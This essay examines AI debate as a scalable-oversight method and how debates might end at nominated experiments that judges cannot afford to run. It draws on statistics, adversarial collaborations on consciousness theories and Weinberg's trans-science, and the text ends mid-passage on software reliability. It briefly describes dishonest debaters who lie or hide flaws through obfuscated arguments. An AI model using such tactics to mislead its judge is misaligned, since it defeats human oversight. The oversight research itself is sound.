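# Factual disputes that no affordable experiment can settle, and what they mean for AI debate

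## How AI debate works and where experiments come in

AI debate is a method of training and supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. It is one technique for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hypothesized that a person who could never find the answer to a hard question might still be able to tell which of two experts is lying, provided each expert has a strong incentive to expose the other.

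Any such debate has to end at a statement that the judge can accept or reject without further argument. In some factual disputes, an experiment can provide that end point. One debater predicts what a test will show, and the judge runs the test to settle the argument. Many other factual disputes can't be settled this way. For example, there are answers to whether a particular sanction prevented a war and how a tax change will have affected wages in thirty years, but no test that anyone could pay for, wait for or get permission to run would supply them.

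### The debate game

In the simplest version of AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The *judge*, who is a human or a weaker model that people trust to stand in for one, reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, who might be whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by letting the other's falsehoods pass. The debates take place during training. Afterwards the system can answer without debating, and the hope is that many rounds of play have made honesty the winning strategy.

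That hope depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither agent has mentioned the beaches or the February temperatures. All the possible points and counterpoints form a large tree, and the debate follows a single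 path through it. That path is still evidence about the rest of the tree, because each agent picked the statement that would hurt the other most, so if Bali had a worse flaw than the passport problem, Alice should have raised it.

The statement at the end of the path is a *leaf claim*. The debate stops dividing the question there, and the judge must accept or reject the statement directly. In an example from arithmetic, Alice states how many primes lie below a number so large that no judge could count them. She also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. For a range of about a trillion numbers, forty halvings reduce the dispute to one integer. The judge only has to add and subtract until then, and finally checks whether that integer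 is prime.

Irving and colleagues connect this to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time, working alone, can check only answers that come with a short proof (the class called NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a limited amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They call the comparison only an analogy, and debate has so far worked less well with real judges and models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its research plans, reviews mixed results. Debate worked with strong human debaters but stopped working when GPT-4 replaced them. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. The weak point may be the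 judging. A newer study states its finding in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

Even a perfect judge has to be able to check the final claim a debate reaches. In the 2018 paper's one formal experiment, two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. Each declared which digit it was, and then they took turns revealing single pixels. The lying agent could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, it was 48.2% and 85.2%.

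In an informal variant with human players, the players argue in ordinary language about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel in the whole game. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. Most claims about pixels therefore never need checking, because both players know that they could be checked.

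Debate cannot settle a factual question if the judge has no access to evidence bearing on it. Irving and colleagues require that whatever the agents reveal to the judge be impossible to fake, and they give a covered coin as the limiting case. Whether the coin landed heads or tails is a factual question, but more argument does not help a judge who cannot see it. Irving and colleagues would let an agent win by arguing that nobody can know, though that would not settle how the coin landed.

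### The box that makes electricity forever

An experiment is one way to settle a factual dispute about the physical world. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, suggested this to a user called bhauth in the comments on Shah, Farquhar and Dragan's *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the team's research posted on August 20, 2024.

Bhauth had complained that arguments often depend on whether a kind of thing is common or rare, and that checking this empirically can cost too much. Shah was not convinced. He said that to argue that snow is rare in Africa, he would cite weather data or the nearness of the equator rather than visit random places there and look for snow. Bhauth responded with a hypothetical in which an inventor shows your boss a large box that supposedly produces electricity endlessly, and you have to argue against the inventor in front of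 the boss. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know the concept or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, the box delivers a little electricity, and the boss is impressed. If you propose to survey machines in general, the inventor points at the sun and the stars, which have kept going for as long as anyone has watched. Bhauth noted that it isn't very practical to wait for them to burn out.

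Shah saw several solutions. The least ambitious is to argue that the demonstration supports "some electricity" but not "infinitely much". He also proposed repeatedly dividing the claim about perpetual motion until it becomes a prediction about the outcome of a particular experiment, "which the boss can then perform to determine a winner." This is a *nominated experiment*, a test that a debater names along with a predicted outcome, and that the judge or a trusted system then runs to settle a leaf claim. The boss would still not understand thermodynamics, but Shah does not consider this a defect, because debate aims at good supervision of claims that the judge does not understand.

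Bhauth doubted that the division could get that far. Drawing a conclusion about every possible machine from a practical number of experiments requires abstractions like potential energy, entropy and Noether's theorem (which derives conservation laws from symmetries), and the boss in the story has none of them. Without them, someone would have to test each type of machine separately.

Shah then sketched how the argument against the box would divide into claims: energy is conserved, electricity is a form of energy, the box has no infinite source of energy, and so the box cannot produce infinite electricity. The inventor has to dispute one of these, and the debate continues on that claim alone. If the inventor disputes the conservation of energy, the debate moves to claims such as that people have tested the principle many times, that the confirming results outweigh the rest, and that scientists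 overwhelmingly accept it. Bhauth asked what would happen if the judge could not grasp "energy" or "conservation" at all, however patiently someone explained them. Shah did not expect such a wide gap, given unlimited time for explanation and a plan to keep debaters and judge fairly close in ability. Bhauth thought that gaps this wide already exist between people, and neither persuaded the other.

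Shah has the stronger argument on the narrow point about understanding, and I think many readers would agree. But his worked example shows less about experiments than it seems to.

The boss can check the statement "People have tested the principle many times" by reading the records, because physicists did the experiments long ago. Designing a new test of the box is harder than it seems. A hidden battery holding ten kilowatt-hours would light a ten-watt bulb for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, so the boss would learn almost nothing from a month of steady light. However long the test ran, it could only disprove the claim that the box runs forever. The sensible experiment is to open the box, if the inventor allows it.

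Shah added two qualifications. He sees debate as a way to find the best answer given what the AI knows, which may not be the true answer, so it does not cover an inventor who sincerely believes in the box. He also expected the division to run into the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard pieces and the honest debater cannot tell which piece contains the flaw. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, that makes some progress on this problem. The opponent assigns probabilities to the pieces, and the dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable. This may help find the right leaf, but it does not make that leaf easier to test.

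### An oracle that always answers

The theory of debate already has a place for a nominated experiment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a weakness of the 2018 result, which allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The debaters and the judge can all query an *oracle*, a source that answers their queries. The oracle stands mainly for human judgment, but the paper also includes search results, observations from a camera or sensor, and the outputs of other software.

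In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of a long computation, and the other points to a single step and calls it a mistake. The judge checks only that step. The judge makes a constant number of oracle queries however long the computation is, so a rater could supervise the drafting of an entire legal contract by reading a fixed number of its sentences.

Constant does not mean small, at least once the oracle's answers vary from one query to the next, as human opinions and physical measurements do. The debater then states a probability for the disputed answer, and the judge estimates the same probability by asking repeatedly. The protocol sets the number of repetitions at

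$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil,$$

where $K$ limits how far the final result can shift when the oracle's probabilities shift. With $K = 1$ and the natural logarithm, $r$ comes to about 20 million, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. These constants serve a proof and are no estimate of practical costs. Still, it matters what the judge is repeating. Software can put the same query to a model millions of times; nobody can do that with a field trial.

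Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review includes only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. One debater excludes a study and gives a probability of three quarters that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it. The other debater objects, so the question goes to human raters. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The oracle here reports opinions about a trial that somebody else has already paid for and finished, and does not have to run one itself.

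The formal model treats human judgments and experiments alike, as queries to an oracle. In its basic form, the oracle is a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible query and replies in a single step. This is a reasonable enough model of human judgment, since a rater will give some opinion on almost anything. But it leaves out the main difficulty with experiments, because it counts queries and cannot represent one that costs a billion dollars, one whose answer arrives in 2060, or one that never gets an answer.

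The model also assumes that debaters can predict the oracle's replies during training, without consulting it, from what they learned in pretraining and in earlier debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' skill. The assumption requires even more skill when the query is an experiment of a kind that nobody has ever run, because there are no past outcomes to learn from.

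Later theoretical work still uses the oracle. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the judge settles the disputed step with the oracle's help. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines how to keep information private in checks that depend on outside answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with one prover, under extra assumptions, and leaves experimental validation to future work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) includes a trial, presented as a proof of concept, on simple majority votes over partial views of 50 selected images.

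### What people have built

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no system in which opposing debaters name a real experiment and a judge runs it to decide the winner. The debates that researchers run consist of text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argue over factual claims by citing reference sources. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge is told that no one has access to tools, which rules out running code, searching or using a calculator. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) comes a little closer to using experiments, because its prompt tells debaters to look for decisive tests, such as a counterexample, and to run each test against both sides. But the judge sees only the written argument, so it learns about a test only through a debater's account.

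Automated research has the opposite gap, because it runs real experiments but nobody wins or loses the argument. The nearest system is *AutoResearchClaw* (2026). Three agents first argue over hypotheses: an Innovator proposes risky ones, a Pragmatist considers whether the hardware and time allow a test, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. Another component merges their views into two to four falsifiable hypotheses. The system then runs the experiments, and a second panel of three argues over the results. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) picks experiments by how well they would separate rival hypotheses, using a computed measure of how much the hypotheses disagree. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes AI co-scientist, which refines its hypotheses through simulated scientific debates and ranks them in head-to-head matches.

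The absence is weak evidence about what exists inside companies. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's oversight team works mostly on experiments with various forms of debate, which it has not yet published. Debates about code are another likely exception, since testing code costs almost nothing.

Nothing in these designs suggests that a nominated experiment would be hard to add when a computer can run it in a few minutes. But while AutoResearchClaw can drop a hypothesis that its Pragmatist finds too expensive and try another, a debate has to answer the question it was given, and its path may end at a test that would take forty years. What happens when a debater names an experiment that nobody can run?

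## What makes an experiment decisive and what makes it affordable

A nominated experiment can leave a dispute open because nobody can run it, or because the judge runs it and the two sides still disagree almost as much as before. A bigger budget doesn't solve the second problem, so it helps to separate what an experiment could show from what it costs.

### How far a result moves two people

The strength of a result is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If a blood reading turns up in 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it, the reading has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the disease. To update a probability, one converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts back.

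Suppose Alice gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 20%, so her odds are 4 to 1 and his are 1 to 4. If an experiment supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 4, Alice moves to 16 to 1 (94%) and Bob moves to even odds (50%), so he still doesn't agree with her. With a ratio of 20, Alice moves to 80 to 1 (about 99%) and Bob to 5 to 1 (83%), so both now think the claim is probably true. Getting Bob to 95% would take a ratio of 76.

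An experiment is *decisive* if its possible outcomes are strong enough evidence to bring both sides to the same conclusion. How strong the evidence must be depends on how confident each side was to begin with. If Bob had started at 1%, a likelihood ratio of 20 would have left him at 17%. Some experiments, like leaving a lamp plugged into the inventor's box, can decide a question in only one direction.

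In a famous case from physics, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the sun would bend starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arc seconds, and Newtonian theory predicted 0.87. Two expeditions measured the bending in 1919. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) gives their results as 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45. If the errors follow bell curves with those standard deviations, the less precise measurement favours Einstein by a ratio of only about 3.7 to 1, which would have left Bob just short of 50%. The more precise one favours Einstein by about 80 million to 1.

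### How many observations it takes

A single observation rarely has a ratio of 20. But the ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and the number of observations that a dispute needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log L}{D}.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood ratio that would bring the two sides to agreement, and $n$ is the number of independent observations. $D$ is the average amount each observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio if the hypothesis the ratio favours is true. Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

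Say that half of all patients recover without a certain drug. Alice claims that 60% recover with it, and Bob claims that it does nothing. Each recovery multiplies the odds on Alice's figure by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If Alice is right, the average is

$$D = 0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020.$$

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 150 patients on average. Around half of all trials of that size would fall short of that ratio by chance, so a careful planner would enrol more.

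The numerator grows slowly, so raising the required ratio from 20 to 400 only doubles the number of patients. A small denominator increases the number much more. If Alice claims 51% instead of 60%, $D$ falls to 0.0002 and the trial needs about 15,000 patients, a hundred times as many, to detect a difference one-tenth as large. If she claims 90%, eight patients are enough.

The observations also have to be independent. A hundred patients of one surgeon tell us less than a hundred patients of a hundred surgeons.

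### Duhem's objection

This arithmetic assumes that both sides agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, saw why they might not. Experimenters can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by adding auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instrument works, the sample is clean, and the effect shows up where they are looking. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but experimenters can't tell which by logic alone.

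The ratio of 80 million from the eclipse measurements is not credible, because it assumes that only random error affected the telescope. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the instrument was faulty would reduce the ratio to somewhere in the thousands. That would still be enough for most people, but in many disputes the evidence has a much smaller margin.

Suppose that Alice's theory predicts an effect, and the experiment finds none. The prediction also depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the detector is sensitive enough. If the theory and the assumption are both right, a null result has a probability of 5%. If either is wrong, it has a probability of 80%. Alice suspects that the detector is too weak and gives the assumption 50%, while Bob gives it 95%. For Alice, a null result then has a probability of 42.5% if the theory is right, so it is only 1.9 times as likely if the theory is wrong.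 For Bob, it is 9.1 times as likely. Alice's confidence in the theory drops from 80% to 68%, and Bob's drops from 20% to 3%. Both reasoned correctly from the same result, yet the gap between them grew from 60 points to 65.

The usual reply is that disputants can agree on the auxiliary assumptions beforehand. If Alice had accepted Bob's 95% before the test, the null result would have lowered her credence to 30%, and both would have ended up on the same side. She has more reason to accept that figure before the test, when she still expects to win. A judge in an AI debate could make such an agreement a condition of running the experiment. Scientists already do this in adversarial collaborations, where rival camps design an experiment together and write down in advance what each outcome would mean.

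### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's unusually thorough test of that procedure. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as an irreducible whole. Its proponents think this network lies mainly in the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it in a sudden "ignition" and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is essential to this.

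*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023) describes tests that Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues hoped would "provide decisive evidence in favor or against the two theories". The leading theorists on both sides helped choose the tests and endorsed the predictions.

In the experiment, 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front or from one side. Participants watched for a few target pictures, so the researchers could separate the effects of seeing a picture from the effects of needing it for the task. Of the participants, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 sat under sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams with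 no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They tuned their methods on a third of the scanner and magnetic-sensor data and ran the final tests on the rest.

The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. IIT's camp expected to find it mainly at the back, and GNWT's camp expected it in the prefrontal cortex too. A classifier using data from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones. With data from the magnetic sensors, accuracy on face direction was 35% for the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 33%, and even that small difference may have come from signals leaking in from elsewhere.

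The second prediction was about timing. IIT predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, while GNWT predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly when the picture appeared and again when it vanished. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 stayed active the whole time, which was enough for IIT to pass, although information about orientation faded after half a second. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. A looser search found one electrode that responded twice, but it fired too early to match the prediction.

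Both theories also predicted synchronised activity between brain areas. IIT predicted that the areas that recognise faces or objects would synchronise with the early visual cortex for as long as the picture lasted, and GNWT predicted that they would synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex. The agreed measure supported neither prediction, but the evidence was also weak here. For the implanted electrodes, the Bayes factors against IIT's prediction (likelihood ratios averaged over all the values that each hypothesis allows) ran from 1.15 to 4.9. Someone who was 80% sure that the synchrony existed should have dropped to 78% at the low end and 45% at the high end. The researchers did find GNWT's link with the prefrontal cortex when they tried a different measure as an exploration.

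Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict on the theories and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Both camps held to their theories. IIT's proponents counted the first two predictions as confirmed and blamed the third result largely on having too few electrodes in the early visual cortex, which had only 12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the analysis had relaxed an agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues did relax the rule, but they report that the stricter version gave similar results.

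On the other side, the preprint *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* lists the ignition at the start of each picture among several confirmed predictions. The missing ignition at the end is harder to explain away, because the same prefrontal regions responded strongly to the start and other regions responded to the end. But the published protocol was slightly ambiguous about this prediction. Melloni and colleagues expect an ignition at the end in one passage, but only "possibly" in another. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading GNWT theorist, argued that a proper evaluation should wait for the consortium's second experiment.

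Some of this may be stubbornness, but Negro, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, defends it as rational. Lakatos held that a theory has a core surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses, and that scientists normally revise the auxiliary hypotheses when a prediction fails. They go wrong only if the revisions stop producing new predictions, or if none of the new predictions come true. Even then, only a better research programme can displace the old one. This may describe science well, but it is little help to a judge who needs an answer this year.

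The agreement between the camps made each side state what would count as failure, and IIT's proponents admitted that their third prediction had failed. But Ferrante and colleagues concede that the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they instead tested claims about location and timing in the brain, which a theorist can revise while keeping the core. Melloni and colleagues had already labelled IIT's claim about location an "auxiliary prediction". The plan gave some predictions more weight than others but had no formal method for combining mixed results from several instruments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, also finds the more important lesson in the measurements rather than the theories.

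Negro borrows a stricter standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if the result is very probable when the hypothesis is true and very improbable when it is false. Cogitate's test of its first prediction is not severe, because several other theories also place consciousness at the back of the brain or require the front. A result can therefore favour IIT over GNWT by a large ratio while both are wrong. Evidence in an AI debate can likewise favour one debater by a large ratio when neither has the right answer.

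Intrepid, another adversarial collaboration, deals with part of this by fixing the method of comparison in advance. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a Bayesian scheme for comparing the theories on their registered predictions. But *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about an experiment that does not directly target it, and its proponents then have little confidence in the prediction. If such a prediction fails, the ratio is close to 1.

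In a debate, a judge using Cogitate's criteria could have settled a leaf claim such as "the prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture vanishes". But the judge could not have used that result to choose between the two theories unless the debaters had committed, before the test, to what the leaf claim implied for the larger question.

### Four separate costs

An *affordable experiment* is one that people can run with the money, time and permissions available before they have to decide. The number of independent cases that exist is also a limit. Any one of these four limits can make an experiment impossible even if it easily meets the other three.

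Cogitate ran into several of these obstacles. The group first met in early 2018 and published in April 2025, too late for a decision due in 2022. The participating laboratories' ethics committees had to approve the work. Electrodes inside the skull give the sharpest recordings, but only patients who need them for medical reasons have them. The protocol called for fifty such patients, but the consortium recruited 34, and kept three who had fallen slightly short of the required performance because replacements were hard to find. More money could not have put more electrodes in the early visual cortex, since their placement depended on the patients' treatment.

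Calendar time matters most when the thing being tested is meant to last. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg contrasts a jet engine, which engineers can build and test at full size, with the Aswan Dam. Such a structure may serve for a hundred years, so even if someone paid for a full-scale prototype, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting the next one.

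Permission is a separate limit. A trial that assigned teenagers to smoke would be cheap, but no ethics committee would allow it. The number of cases may be the hardest limit of all. Money can often speed up research by paying several laboratories to work at once. But if the sample-size rule calls for 150 independent financial crises and only forty have ever occurred, no amount of money, patience or official permission will supply the rest.

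### What an answer is worth

Whether a price is too high depends on what the answer is for. The *value of information* is how much a decision or forecast is expected to improve if someone answers a given question first. For a decision, it is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U_a \mid r)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U_a),$$

where $a$ is an available action, $U_a$ is its payoff and $r$ is the result of the test. The left-hand term is what you can expect if you choose after seeing the result, and the right-hand term is what you can expect if you choose now.

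Suppose a health ministry is considering a screening programme that costs $1 billion. The programme will bring $3 billion in benefits if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the ministry thinks it has a 40% chance of working. The expected net gain is $200 million, so without further evidence the ministry should go ahead. With a perfect trial, the ministry would gain a net $2 billion if the programme works and lose nothing if it doesn't, for an expected gain of $800 million. The trial is therefore worth up to $600 million, less the cost of any delay. A trial that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the programme works, would still be worth $460 million, though its likelihood ratio is only 9.

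Now suppose somebody offers the ministry a survey for $1,000. Its most discouraging possible result is 1.25 times as likely if the programme fails as if it works, so that result would lower the ministry's estimated chance of success from 40% to about 35%. The programme is worth funding at any chance above a third, so the ministry would go ahead whatever the survey found, and the survey is worth nothing for this decision.

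A decisive experiment can still have little value. A test that brought Alice and Bob into complete agreement would be worthless to the ministry if it would act the same way whatever the result. And a trial that the ministry should be willing to pay $100 million for would be far too expensive for scoring one of thousands of debates in a training run, where a single correct verdict is worth very little. An experiment may therefore be affordable for a debate that informs a government's decision but unaffordable for a debate on the same question that only trains a model.

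### Questions that go beyond science

Weinberg's essay is best known for the term *trans-scientific*, which he applied to questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". He regarded them as factual questions that people can state in scientific language. They go beyond science in three senses.

Some questions would be too expensive to answer. His examples include the harm from very low doses of radiation and the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, and he calculated how large a direct test of each would have to be. In other cases the subject is too variable. Physicists can predict the path of a particular object, but social scientists can at best predict how large groups behave on average, and policy often depends on what one person does. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what Premier Khrushchev would do. The remaining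 questions are about value, such as which branches of science deserve the most support.

That last sense fits badly with Weinberg's own definition, because he writes that such questions concern what is valuable rather than what is true. They are therefore not questions of fact, and no experiment would settle them at any price. Only the other two senses matter for factual disputes, and they overlap with the limits above. The low-dose experiment would be too expensive, and a forecast about Khrushchev in October 1962 can't be tested mainly because there are too few cases.

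A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called the concept useful but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutional mechanisms of science inherently cannot answer with questions they cannot answer yet because current knowledge is limited. The objection is a good one, and Weinberg's own essay gives examples that support it. He recalls that many problems in social science probably required more manpower than was available until large computers arrived. He also describes how engineers cut the emissions of nuclear reactors to a hundredth of the old limit or less, which brought the disputed doses closer to a level that all scientists could accept.

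A dispute can seem untestable simply because no one has thought of a test. Before 2018, integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) had developed side by side for years without a direct comparison, although one was possible. Designing it took a meeting and some months of work by people who disagreed.

The sample-size rule can show that one kind of observation will never be enough, but it cannot rule out a better kind. Comparing recovery rates of 51% and 50% takes about 15,000 patients. If someone finds a blood marker that appears in 90% of patients when the drug works and 50% when it doesn't, eight patients are enough to settle the same dispute. So a proof that an experiment is unaffordable covers only the designs people have considered. The exception is a dispute that can't be settled without something nobody can create, such as a second Cuban missile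 crisis.

Debate has a modest advantage here. If Alice claims that no affordable test exists, Bob can refute her by naming one, and he has good reason to if he expects the result to support him. If he doesn't name one, that is some evidence that she is right. The evidence is stronger if Bob is good at designing experiments and would want the answer to come out.

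## Rare events and very small effects

Weinberg's first example of a trans-scientific question is whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise it by half a per cent. This mattered for policy because regulators had decided that a yearly dose of about this size was acceptable for part of the population. Weinberg wrote that detecting the rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level and 195 million at the 60% level.

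### Why it takes so many mice

Suppose an experiment uses $N$ mice and exposes half of them. A fraction $p$ of the unexposed mice carry a new mutation, and the radiation raises that fraction by a proportion $\delta$. The two groups should then differ by $\delta p$, but chance alone makes them differ by around $\sqrt{4p/N}$. For the real difference to be $z$ times the chance one, the experiment needs

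$$N \approx \frac{4z^2}{\delta^2 p}.$$

Because $\delta$ is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many mice. In a footnote to his essay, Weinberg estimates that about 10 million mice would be needed if researchers ignored how fast the dose arrives and raised it thirtyfold, to roughly what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years. Dividing 8 billion by 30 squared gives a similar figure, 9 million.

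The confidence level determines $z$, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95% and 0.253 at 60%. The ratio of their squares is 42, close to the ratio of 41 between Weinberg's two totals, so he probably used a calculation like this one. His totals fit a background rate of about 5 mutations per 100,000 mice.

The 60% experiment needs only 195 million mice, but it would show an effect 40% of the time when there was none. If the radiation does raise the rate by half a per cent, the data from those mice would typically favour that hypothesis over "no effect" by a likelihood ratio of 1.03 to 1. With 8 billion mice the ratio would typically be about 4 to 1, and a ratio of 20 to 1 would take nearly 18 billion.

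The true effect may also be much smaller. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that at low doses the harm grows with the square of the dose. In that case 150 millirems, which is a two-hundredth of the doubling dose, would raise the mutation rate by one part in 40,000. Detecting that would take about 320 trillion mice, and the result still wouldn't settle the question for humans. No finite experiment can prove that a dose is harmless, because an effect too small for it to detect would still be possible.

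### What a clean record can show

When an event is rare, the usual result of a test is that nothing happens. If the event has a probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If an event has a small probability $p$ of happening in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is about $e^{-np}$. This chance falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, or about 3. So if nothing has happened in $n$ trials, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for the reaction rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero.

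Weinberg's second example was a catastrophic reactor accident, with an estimated probability of one in ten million per reactor per year. He noted that nobody could measure this by building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that test would not be decisive. Over its ten million reactor-years, it should produce one accident on average if the estimate is right. But there would be a 37% chance of no accidents and a 26% chance of two or more. If none occurred, the test would show only that the rate was below three in ten million.

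Confirming the estimate by the rule of three would require the thousand reactors to run for 30,000 years without an accident. Reactors exactly as safe as estimated would have a 95% chance of failing that test.

The dispute is easier to settle if the two sides' estimates are far apart. If Bob thinks the rate is one in ten thousand, 30,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against him, and a thousand reactors would reach that total in thirty years.

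### Fault trees

Engineers calculate figures like one in ten million without waiting for accidents. They draw a fault tree (Weinberg calls it an accident tree), which lists the sequences of component failures that could cause a catastrophe, then multiply the failure rates along each branch and add the results. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once in a hundred years, the backup pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, and the last emergency system fails once in a hundred. If these failures are independent, all three coincide once in ten million years.

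A debater would also try to make the claim checkable by a judge in this way, replacing one impossible experiment with several affordable ones. For example, a factory can test the leaf claim "The backup pump fails once in a thousand starts" by running several thousand starts.

But the multiplication also depends on the leaf claim that the tree includes every way for the plant to fail, which no pump test can check. Weinberg considered such calculations suspect partly because nobody can prove this claim. If the tree omits a sequence that happens once in 100,000 years, the true rate is about a hundred times the calculated one, however carefully the engineers measured everything else. Bob can win by naming a missing sequence, but if he can't name one, how much that should reassure us depends on how good he is at thinking of ways the plant could fail.

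The branches may also depend on each other. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators that were supposed to back each other up. At a rate of one in ten million, a thousand reactors running from 1972 to 2026 would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of even one catastrophe. The world has never had that many reactors, yet it has had both Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is a good reason to distrust very small numbers that come from multiplication, though it doesn't refute the estimate for the American designs Weinberg had in mind.

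### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers systems such as aircraft controls, for which the accepted chance of failure can be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli write that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure is also too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

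Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they extended it to the required rate of about 3 failures per quadrillion inputs. If the trend continued that far beyond the data, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

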